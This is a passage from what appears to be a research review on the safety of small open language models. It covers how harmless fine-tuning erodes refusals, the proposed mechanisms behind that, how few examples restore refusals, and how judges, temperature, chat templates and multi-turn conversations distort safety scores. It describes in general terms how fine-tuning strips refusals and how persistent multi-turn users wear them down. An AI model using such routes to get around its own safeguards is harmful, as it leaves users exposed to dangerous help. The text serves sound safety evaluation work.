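| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% | 36.5% |

Gemma lost many of its refusals, even with the weaker correction. Llama barely changed after training in English but got clearly worse after training in Hindi. Qwen fulfilled most of the requests before training and fewer afterwards, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so the change may not be an improvement. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was breaking down.

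In the Llama row, the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B stayed below 40% after harmless English training, far below Fraser and colleagues' 73% to 82%. The gap could mean that they started from the base model, but they also used almost 15 times as many examples and up to five passes, which could explain it. The Llama result shows that the chat version can go through some harmless training with little weakening of its refusals.

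Testing only in English can also miss weakened refusals. When Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on Portuguese examples, it fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance with harmful requests in English mostly fell after training in other languages.

### How much depends on the training settings?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause most of the loss. They fine-tuned chat models on Dolly, first with ordinary settings and then with the best they could find. The main changes were to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and to the number of examples behind each update. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to AdvBench, a set of direct requests, and their scores on a separate set of harmless prompts:

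| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary settings | Harmful answers, best settings | Harmless prompts, ordinary | Harmless prompts, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0% | 4.6% | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 88.6 | 80.0 |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 82.9 | 77.6 |

The better settings prevented most of the harmful answers, and Llama's MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89, so its safety gain didn't come from learning less. But the two smaller models still gave harmful answers to more than one request in eight. All three models also did worse on the harmless prompts, so some of the improvement may come from a general reluctance to answer.

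The choice of data made at least as much difference. Llama gave harmful answers to 18.5% of the requests after training on Alpaca, but to none after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless instruction set. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* proposes an explanation based on how similar the new data are to the original safety data. Of the three datasets, ORCA was the most similar to the safety data Kim and colleagues used for comparison, but the similarity was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they doubt that it explains the result by itself.

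A newer study found much larger losses. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two chat models on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They either updated all of the parameters or used LoRA:

| Model and method | Harmful answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all parameters | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 | 28.0 |
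| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all parameters | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3 | 71.7 |

The jump to 75.4% after 100 harmless examples (only 25 updates) is the most alarming result here, but the training settings were harsh. The same 25 updates cut Llama's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0, and training on 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0, close to the 25 expected from guessing. A developer who did even a basic check of the model's knowledge would probably discard that version.

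Llama fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 examples is the more worrying case, because its harmful-answer rate rose to 45% while its MMLU score barely fell. Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-answer rate rose by less than two percentage points with the same method and data.

Choosing fine-tuning settings for task accuracy can also preserve safety. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues did this for tasks such as school mathematics, two 8-billion-parameter models generally ended near their original harmful-answer rates. But *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep while it gains a new ability. If such limits constrain real models, good settings can reduce the loss of safety but won't always remove it.

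### Forgetting

The oldest explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill because new training overwrites the parameters that skill depends on. Nothing in Dolly or Alpaca trains the model to keep refusing, so its refusals could weaken.

If fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training, adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data should help. When Kim and colleagues mixed such examples into the Dolly data, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 16.0% to 4.8%, with only a small drop on MT-Bench. This fits the forgetting account but doesn't confirm it, because safety examples would help whether fine-tuning erased the refusals or only made them less likely.

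### Drift of the parameters

A second explanation is that a chat model refuses reliably only while its parameters stay within a region that some researchers call a safety basin. Fine-tuning moves the parameters, and if they leave this region, the model stops refusing reliably before it loses other abilities.

Kim and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of Llama 2 Chat without further training. At a certain noise level the refusals disappeared, while the quality of ordinary answers declined only slowly. They also found that fine-tuned models whose parameters had moved further tended to give more harmful answers.

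Distance from the old parameters can't be the whole explanation, though. Kim and colleagues also tried L2 regularisation, which in this kind of work usually penalises movement away from those parameters. It lowered the rate only from 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly and not at all on Alpaca.

The direction of movement may matter more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (not the team behind the survey of 59 models), fine-tuned one copy of a model on harmful answers and trained another with DPO to prefer safe ones. The difference between each copy and the original gave them a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. They then fine-tuned the original on harmless data and measured how far it had moved along each direction $V$ by step $t$:

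$$p(t) = \frac{\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\; V\rangle}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the starting parameters and $\theta_t$ are the parameters at step $t$. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular.

Movement along the danger direction grew throughout training in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on both Dolly and Alpaca, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. Safety often declined in two phases. On Dolly, Qwen3-8B moved quickly at first, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed, but the score dropped below 1. One would expect this if the model had reached the edge of a safe region.

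A difference in training method confounds the comparison, because the danger direction came from supervised fine-tuning and the safety direction from DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless data may resemble the danger direction partly because both teach the model to answer every question directly. A third direction, from supervised fine-tuning on unrelated harmless data, would have shown how much of the movement was specific to danger.

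A further experiment, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, is more convincing. They scored each harmless example by how far it would push the model towards danger rather than safety, and built five training sets of 1,000 examples, ordered from the highest scores to the lowest. After training on these sets, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% of harmful requests, in the predicted order. The rates also fell steadily from the first set to the last in 9 of the other 11 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction.

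Hawkins and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a simple account in which more drift means weaker refusals. They measured drift in the models' internal responses to harmful and harmless prompts, not in the parameters. In both Llama models, the versions that had drifted least showed the largest rises in compliance. Training in English usually caused more drift than training in other languages, but often changed compliance less.

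### A broken link between recognition and refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal, a step they call safety routing. They studied this in a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned first on 10,000 extra safety examples and then on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca.

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and researchers can convert the state after any layer into scores for the next word. Guo and colleagues did this at the start of the answer and compared words typical of refusing, $\mathcal{R}$, with words typical of complying, $\mathcal{C}$:

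$$m_\ell = \max_{t\in\mathcal{R}} z_\ell(t) \;-\; \max_{t\in\mathcal{C}} z_\ell(t)$$

Here $z_\ell(t)$ is the score of word $t$ after layer $\ell$, and a positive margin $m_\ell$ means that refusal scores higher than compliance. Before the harmless training, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

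They next copied the internal state of the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. The later the layer, the more effect this had, and at the final layer it restored 96.9% of the original margin. However, copying the final layer's state is almost the same as copying the answer, because the model then only has to convert that state into word scores. The gradual increase across the earlier layers is better evidence that the change happens late.

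The third test concerns curvature, which measures how sharply the model's behaviour responds to a small change in its parameters. Moving a distance $a$ in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ disturbs the behaviour by roughly:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,a^2$$

After the 100 harmless examples, the highest curvature for refusals in one part of the final layer was 11.2 times its earlier value, so a step of the same size would damage refusals about 11 times as much. In a comparison model trained on science questions, it was only 1.2 times its earlier value. This again points to the last layers. However, curvature doesn't explain the first few updates very well, because the extra safety training had lowered it about a hundredfold in most layers, which by the same formula should have made the refusals unusually hard to disturb.

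Guo and colleagues also tested whether the damage comes from a few unusual examples that conflict directly with the safety training. They fine-tuned Llama models on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with it, and the models still gave harmful answers to 53% to 71% of the requests, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. This seems to contradict the large differences that Wang, Zhang and colleagues found between their five sets. The most likely reason is that Guo and colleagues updated all the parameters in this test, with settings harsh enough to damage a model whatever the examples were. The two teams also chose their examples by different methods.

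These accounts can overlap, since drift in the late layers could break the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, which would look like forgetting in the model's outputs. But restoring refusals should take a lot of new safety data if training erased what the model knew about harmful requests, and only a small repair if just that link is broken.

### Can the model recover its refusals?

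The evidence suggests that a small amount of safety training can restore refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had broken the models' refusals, Guo and colleagues trained them on 10 safety examples, and the rate of harmful answers returned to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Making every answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced harmful answers, without any training. The rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with only 256. Because a fixed phrase teaches the model nothing about which requests are dangerous, the drop suggests that the model still recognises harm. But the phrase also makes refusal the natural continuation of any answer, even to a harmless question, so this evidence is weaker than the figures make it look.

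*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* supports the same view. It reports that fine-tuned models keep the overall shape of their loss on harmful content, which suggests that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the parameter space rather than erasing it.

Guo and colleagues checked the repaired models on MMLU and two other knowledge and reading tests. Most scores barely changed, but one Llama model lost 10.6 points on yes-or-no reading questions. None of these tests measures false refusals, so the repaired models may also turn down harmless requests that sound risky.

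## When does a safety score for a small model mislead?

A safety score can be badly wrong even when the tester follows the benchmark's instructions. In one experiment, a small model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% after training on school science questions. Training of this kind often left models answering everything with a single letter, and the judge marked many of those letters as harmful.

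The experiment comes from a study in which Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose fine-tuning settings for accuracy, as most developers would. They started with the chat versions of two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion). They fine-tuned each model separately on five harmless datasets: Alpaca's general instructions, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC), and true-or-false questions about a short passage (BoolQ). For each pairing of model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, saving 400 checkpoints in total. Every checkpoint answered the same 1,840 unsafe prompts, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers.

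Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and then less common again. Only the 1-billion-parameter Llama became less safe on average. These are the rates for the most accurate version of each model on the four datasets with checkable answers:

| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
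| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Most of the changes are small, apart from a large improvement in Qwen3-4B on three datasets and the two very high rates for the Qwen models trained on ARC.

The choice of prompts could reverse the conclusion about whether training made a model safer. After training on GSM8K, the larger Llama gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model to SORRY-Bench's prompts, but more to 500 clearly harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection. The BeaverTails prompts include requests for help with poisoning a teacher and altering a gift certificate, so the BeaverTails result is probably more relevant to illegal advice.

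### Meaningless answers that count as harmful

In ARC, every correct answer is one letter. A model trained on it long enough may reply to everything that way, including a request for help with a crime. Training on BoolQ has the same effect, with "true" and "false". In one example, a user who claimed to have killed a friend asked for a guide to destroying the evidence. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama began to refuse and then gave tips anyway. The version trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE". Llama Guard marked both answers unsafe, although "FALSE" gives no help.

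Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined one Qwen3-4B checkpoint trained on ARC, whose answers were mostly single characters. Llama Guard marked many of these answers unsafe. The researchers suggest this happened because such answers are too unlike the conversations Llama Guard was trained on. Llama Guard also takes the request as input, so an alarming request may determine the label when the answer contains almost nothing.

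To measure coherence, they used perplexity, which is high when another language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of $L$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_L$, it is:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the other model, OpenAI's old GPT-2, assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Qwen3-4B checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to give harmful answers more often.

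Training on short answers doesn't always inflate the score. Qwen3-4B's rate was only 5.2% after training on BoolQ. Short answers can also be meaningful. For example, a bare "no" would be a real and offensive answer to a safety prompt about whether women are clever enough for senior jobs. A tester therefore can't correct the score by deleting every short answer or subtracting a fixed amount.

The same error can make a safety fix look better than it is. SafeLoRA adjusts the changes made by fine-tuning so that they interfere less with a model's safety training. In Qwen3-4B trained on ARC, it appeared to cut harmful answers from 48.7% to 4.5%. But SafeLoRA also made the models trained on ARC and BoolQ more coherent, so part of the drop probably occurred because the judge was scoring coherent sentences.

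Other experiments have run into this problem too. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, changed the internal states of several models while they answered. One of them read 30 answers that Llama Guard had marked unsafe and an automatic check had flagged as incoherent. All 30 were meaningless. The team therefore counted an answer as harmful only if it was both unsafe and coherent:

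$$h_i = J_i \times C_i$$

$J_i$ is 1 if the judge marks answer $i$ unsafe, and $C_i$ is 1 if the answer passes the coherence check. If either is 0, the result is 0.

This rule helps, but it wasn't enough for the smallest model, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. With one strong change to its internal states, Llama Guard still rated 47.7% of its answers as both unsafe and coherent. The figure was 0.8% with the HarmBench classifier, which checks whether an answer carries out the harmful request. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model given prompts from the same source, the two classifiers gave similar figures under the strongest change, 39.0% and 36.8%. The changes had badly damaged the Gemma model's reasoning, so many of its answers may have looked like normal text without containing anything useful.

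### High compliance with little harm

A compliance judge and a harm judge can also disagree when both are working properly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the two judges using the models trained on Alpaca, which answer in ordinary text, and found that compliance rates were generally higher than harmful-answer rates.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how far apart the two rates can be. A model responds to the same 100 harmful requests before and after more training.

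| What the model does | Compliance judge | Harm judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refused | Safe | 30 | 15 |
| Explains the danger without usable details | Refused | Safe | 10 | 10 |
| Writes what the user wanted, but too mild to hurt anyone | Fulfilled | Safe | 45 | 65 |
| Gives usable help with something harmful | Fulfilled | Harmful | 15 | 10 |
| **Compliance rate** | | | **60%** | **75%** |
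| **Harmful-answer rate** | | | **15%** | **10%** |

The first model has a high compliance rate and a fairly low harmful-answer rate. After training, one rate is higher and the other is lower, so a developer could truthfully report either a loss or a gain in safety.

Between the first and fifth passes through the data, the smallest Llama model's rate of harmful answers fell while its compliance rate rose overall. This may help explain why Fraser and colleagues, who measured compliance, found that later passes did not make small models safer, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who mostly measured harm, found that they did. The two measures also agreed least in the smaller models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that less coherent answers confused the judges.

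Which rate matters more depends on whether the developer wants to know how well the model refuses or how much damage it could do today.

A safety score also depends on how the tester counts partial answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, used a judge with a middle label for limited or hedged help. Llama-3.1-8B fully complied in 5.9% of its answers to harmful requests and partly complied in another 10.9%. With only two labels, a tester could report a compliance rate of 5.9% or 16.8% for the same answers, depending on whether partial answers counted as compliance.

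A crude compliance judge can also miss a refusal that lacks the usual wording. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, removed stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" from a set of safety training examples and kept only the reasons for refusing. When a user asked how to blow up a house, a Llama model trained on these examples explained that this was illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help, without ever saying no. A judge that searches for set phrases would count this answer as compliance.

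That would be a mistake, because this model was better in some ways. It complied with 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests, the same as a version trained with the stock phrases, and it answered 71% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 39% for that version. It did slightly worse on a second set of harmful requests, complying with 6% compared with the other version's 2%.

Testers can't always solve these problems by giving a judge better instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as judges under different safety policies. Most kept applying the idea of safety they had learned in training, even when the instructions gave a different one. In a test of illegal advice, a judge may therefore still mark answers about alcohol as safe after a tester tells it to apply the laws of a country that bans alcohol.

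### Models that look safe because they misunderstand

The opposite error makes a weak model look safe. A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't fulfil it, and most judges will count its irrelevant answer as safe.

In Wang and colleagues' survey of 59 small models, MobiLlama-1B gave harmful answers to 64% of the plain requests but only 9% of those in one of the more complicated tests. A safe model would normally do better on the plain requests, where the harm is easiest to spot. MobileLLaMA, Dolly and TinyLlama also tended to look safer on complicated prompts than on plain ones.

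To find out why, Wang and colleagues had another model score how relevant each answer was to the harmful goal, from 1 (least relevant) to 3 (most relevant). The model families that seemed to resist complicated prompts best had the lowest relevance scores on them, and the largest drop in score from plain to complicated prompts. A low score alone doesn't prove that a model misunderstood the prompt, since a polite refusal might also score low. But these families readily answered the plain versions, so refusals are unlikely to explain their low scores on the complicated ones.

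Maddula (2026) measured this error in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* by giving misunderstood requests their own label. The other three labels were harmful compliance, safe response, and indeterminate, for answers too garbled to classify. Five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 300 harmful requests in plain English and in several harder-to-read versions.

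The models misunderstood only 4 of the 1,500 plain requests and gave harmful answers to 343. In the three versions that were hardest to read, harmful answers almost disappeared, mostly because the models misunderstood the requests. Maddula traced the 343 requests that had received harmful answers and found that, depending on the version, 235 to 299 now led to a misunderstanding and only 34 to 67 led to a safe response. In one case, Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce in response to a request about attacking a database. An ordinary test would have recorded the drop in harmful answers as a large gain in safety.

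The judge labelled responses as misunderstandings more readily than a human reader did, so these counts may be somewhat too high. Maddula also included no harmless requests in the same hard-to-read forms. Such requests would have shown how much the models struggled with the format in general.

For plain requests to models of this size, misunderstanding is a minor source of error, but it could matter more for much smaller models. In Wang and colleagues' survey, the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to 9 of 70 plain requests, and the 1-billion-parameter version to 16. It's unclear from these rates alone whether the smaller model refuses more reliably, understands less, or differs only by chance. If its lower rate comes from weak understanding, its apparent safety may disappear once the developer makes it more capable.

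Maddula's results also show how an average over several models can mislead. The five models together gave harmful answers to 23% of the plain requests, but no single model's rate was close to that. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 91% of them, and the other four models averaged about 6%.

### Temperature, chat template and single-turn tests

Some errors come from how the tester runs the model. Larsen gave 876 plain harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five runs at each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels in different runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single run matched the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0.

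In Larsen's test, the compliance rate was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, although a higher temperature should make refusals less reliable. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) explains that raising the temperature moves probability from the most likely answer to less likely ones, so if a model would normally refuse, other answers become more likely. Larsen suggests that the models may have produced more answers too incoherent to help anyone, in which case the lower rate reflects worse writing rather than better refusals.

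Some of the variation came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B gave identical text in all five runs for 154 requests, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels for nine of them. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed.

Omitting the chat template can change a score even more. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, ran HarmBench on three small chat models with and without their templates. They also tested a Llama model after training it on Dolly's harmless examples, in a plain format, with a larger Llama as the teacher:

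| Model | Harmful answers with template | Harmful answers without template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B after training on Dolly | 29.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 17.8% |

Training on Dolly more than doubled Llama's rate of harmful answers when the models were tested with the chat template, but without the template the trained model looks slightly safer than the original. Testing both models in the same wrong format is therefore still unfair, because the original loses far more of its refusals without the template than the trained model does.

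Most benchmarks also stop after one answer, but users can continue the conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who keeps pursuing a harmful goal. Llama-3.2-3B's first answers were all safe. By the sixth answer, the share of safe answers had fallen to 43% for a goal involving medical advice and 61% for one involving weapons. By the 51st, it had fallen to 22% and 44%.

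The study used only two opening prompts and one judge, Llama Guard, so its exact percentages may not apply to other requests. A small model's writing may also deteriorate in such a long conversation, and Llama Guard could wrongly flag the result as harmful. Still, a perfect score on first answers is evidently a poor guide to how a model will respond to a persistent user.

Safety tests that use single requests can rank models differently from tests that use conversations. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. DeepSeek-V2-Lite came third on single requests and eighth in conversations.

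### Checks that expose these errors

The most useful check is to read some of the answers, including ones that the judge marked safe. The tester can then correct the judge's overall rate:

$$\hat h = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

Here $q$ is the share of answers that the judge marked harmful, $a$ is the share of those that really are harmful, and $b$ is the share of the remaining answers that are harmful. Suppose a judge marks 48% of a model's answers as harmful. The tester reads 50 of these and finds that 40 are single letters and 10 give real help, so $a$ is 0.2. Among 50 answers marked safe, one is harmful, so $b$ is 0.02. The corrected rate is 0.48 × 0.2 + 0.52 × 0.02, or about 11%. With such small samples, the true rate could easily be 5% or 16%, but it is very unlikely to be near 48%.

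Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside a safety score. This would expose many garbled answers, but it can miss repetitive ones because repetition is easy to predict. In Wang and colleagues' survey, Dolly and Fox had very low perplexity because they kept repeating themselves. TinyLlama also repeated generic phrases when asked how to hurt people. Such answers may count as harmful without containing much usable information. Testers should therefore also report answer length and repetition.

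A language model can also check coherence. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to label each answer as safe or unsafe and, in a separate prompt, as clean or gibberish. The second prompt left out the user's request, so an alarming request couldn't influence the label.

A tester can catch misunderstanding by labeling it separately, as Maddula did, and by giving the model harmless requests of similar length and difficulty. If the model answers those badly too, a low rate of harmful answers is not evidence of a safeguard. If a developer has trained the model to reply with one letter, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format the model will receive in use.

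Adding a different kind of judge, such as a compliance judge alongside a harm judge, shows how much the result depends on the definition of "unsafe". Running a judge twice on the same answers shows how often its verdicts change, and setting its temperature to 0 should reduce these changes. Larsen's results suggest that the model under test needs one run per prompt at temperature 0, three at 0.3, and at least five at 0.7 or above.

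Testers can easily spot a template error by printing one complete prompt, exactly as the model receives it, and comparing it with the developer's documentation. Multi-turn conversations need a separate test, because a model's first answers don't show how it will respond several turns later.

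## Why is safety left out of the evaluation, and do the reasons hold?

Most of the reasons given for leaving harmful requests out of an evaluation are arguments against training a model to refuse them, not against testing how it responds. A developer can run the test without changing the model. The argument that small models contain too little knowledge to be harmful is stronger, but it holds only for some models and some kinds of harm, and a developer would need to test a model to find out whether it applies.

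### What model cards contain

People who download an open model usually learn about it from its model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026:

| What the developer provides | Models (of 500) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
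| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| A use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The three-quarters figure counts safety fields, not test results. Chae and colleagues looked for safety content with a keyword search that included some very broad terms. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers includes any word that begins with "capabilit", and the list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that praises a model's coding capabilities would match both lists. These were the two most common categories, with 288 models for information security and 256 for CBRN, but probably far fewer cards discuss either danger.

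Even a relevant keyword may come from a general warning. Chae and colleagues criticise disclaimers that a model "may generate harmful content" when they come without a test method or examples of failure. Zephyr's card has such a warning. It is true, but a reader can't tell from it whether the model answers 5% of harmful requests or the 83% that Mazeika and colleagues later measured.

A use policy is even further from a test, because it lists what users may not do with the model without showing how the model responds when they try. The 21.2% figure excludes Alibaba's Qwen models (19.2% of the sample) because their cards don't refer to the company's policy. Including them would raise the share to about 40%.

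The number of safety keywords in a model card is also a poor guide to how the model behaves. Chae and colleagues found many in Meta's and Google's cards and few in Qwen's. Yet in Wang and colleagues' survey of 59 small models, the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models gave harmful answers to 10% to 14% of direct requests, while Meta's two Llama 3.2 models did so for 21% and 27%.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. Over 90% of the cards covered evaluation metrics, and about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. Developers used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so readers looking for safety results may struggle to find them.

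Both audits include many kinds and sizes of model, and neither counts how many developers of small chat models published results on harmful requests. Among four technical reports described earlier, those for Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 include such results, while those for Ministral 3 and LFM2 do not. Four reports can't establish a rate, especially since the same institute wrote the first two, but they show that developers of similar models differ in whether they publish these results.

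### Are safety data too hard to distil?

Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they left safety out of the Zephyr project because distillation works only with the output of publicly available models, which makes it harder to create synthetic data about safety.

They don't list the difficulties, but some are easy to guess. A small model that copies a teacher's refusals may also copy the needless ones, so somebody has to separate those from the justified ones. DPO also needs harmful answers to use as rejected examples, and a cautious teacher won't readily supply them.

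These are real obstacles to training, but a safety test needs a list of requests and a judge, not training data. The Zephyr team was already using GPT-4 to mark nearly a thousand answers for its two chat benchmarks. Mazeika and colleagues later tested the finished model on 200 plain requests without having to solve the distillation problem.

Lack of data also looks like a weaker excuse now than it did in 2023. RealSafe-R1 learned both to refuse and to reason from its distillation data, and Guo and colleagues restored lost refusals with a handful of safety examples. Neither result proves that a Zephyr-style recipe could have produced a safe model in 2023.

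If anything, distillation makes testing more necessary. Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage problem", in which people who download a model can't tell whether its refusals came from its developer or from an upstream model. Nobody could have predicted from a list of Zephyr's teacher models how it would respond to a request for a scam message.

### Do leaderboards and users penalise caution?

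A developer who wants attention has good reason to work on the scores that people compare. The first result in the Zephyr paper's abstract is a record score on chat benchmarks for a model of its size, and Tunstall and colleagues describe AlpacaEval's questions as "mostly focused on helpfulness". They also reported a higher MT-Bench score after removing cautious answers from the training data.

Mamirov and colleagues describe the same pressure more generally. Thorough documentation requires staff to run safety evaluations and keep records, so an organisation in a hurry to release its model tends to give documentation lower priority. They add that several templates compete, that engineers and the safety team often work separately, and that users have no practical way to check whether a card is complete.

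Users don't seem to reward careful safety documentation with more downloads. Chae and colleagues compared each model's downloads with the number of safety-related keywords in its model card and found an $R^2$ below 0.01, so one explains less than 1% of the variation in the other. However, the sample contains only the 500 most popular models, so it can't show whether poor documentation kept other models off the list, and a keyword count is a crude measure of care.

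Incentives explain why developers leave out safety tests, but they don't justify it. Tunstall and colleagues ran Zephyr on the Open LLM Leaderboard's multiple-choice tests, which don't measure conversation, to see whether fine-tuning had damaged the base model's reasoning or truthfulness. A developer who checks for that side effect has the same reason to check for a rise in harmful answers.

Another possible reason is that refusals annoy users. The Zephyr and LFM2 teams clearly worried about this, since both filtered cautious answers out of their training data. The concern is reasonable, because refusing harmless questions makes an assistant less useful.

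But a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, as Qwen2.5-7B did in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit. Concern about annoying users is a reason to run the paired test described earlier, because it measures false refusals directly. Without that test, a team that deletes refusals from its data can't tell whether it has removed needless ones, justified ones or both.

### Can the application take care of it?

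One can also argue that safety is the responsibility of the people who build applications with the model. The same model might run in a homework app and in a security laboratory, and only the people who build those products know who will use them and what those users should be allowed to see. They can add a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests or answers. On this view, the model's developer doesn't have to decide what counts as harmful for everyone.

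The argument works best for a company that runs a model on its own servers. It is weaker for small models, whose main attraction is that they run almost anywhere. Wang and colleagues point out that these models usually run on phones and other devices with too little computing power for heavy filters. They also run offline, so nobody can trace misuse the way a cloud provider can. And somebody who downloads the weights and chats with the model directly isn't using an application that could filter its outputs.

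Some good filters are larger than the models they would protect. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open-weight models that label content according to a written policy. The smaller one has about 20 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest of the small chat models. OpenAI warns that both models can take a lot of time and computing power. In its own products, it first runs smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content a similar internal model should examine. A phone could run one of these smaller classifiers, but it would probably make more mistakes than the larger models.

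An application developer who does add a filter still needs to know how much it will have to catch. If a model gives harmful answers at rate $h$ and the filter catches a share $d$ of them, the rate that reaches users is:

$$h_{\text{user}} = h\,(1-d)$$

Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful answers (an invented figure). In the survey, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave harmful answers to 12.9% of direct harmful requests, so with the filter about 1.3% would still get one. For StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat, the rate would fall from 75.7% to about 7.6%. This assumes that the filter works equally well on both models, which it may not. An application developer can't make this estimate without $h$, which the model's developer could measure once for everybody.

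### Does it matter if anyone can alter the weights?

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further and weaken its refusals, and the original developer can't stop them. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers of open models often have no practical way to detect misuse. A low rate of harmful answers at release is therefore weak evidence of what a skilled, determined person could eventually get from the model.

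This is a good argument against relying on refusals to stop such people, but it is much weaker for everyone else. Most people who ask a chat model for help with a petty fraud, or for a cruel message to a classmate, are unlikely to retrain it first. They will use the version they downloaded or one that came with an app, so the released model's refusals are the ones that affect them.

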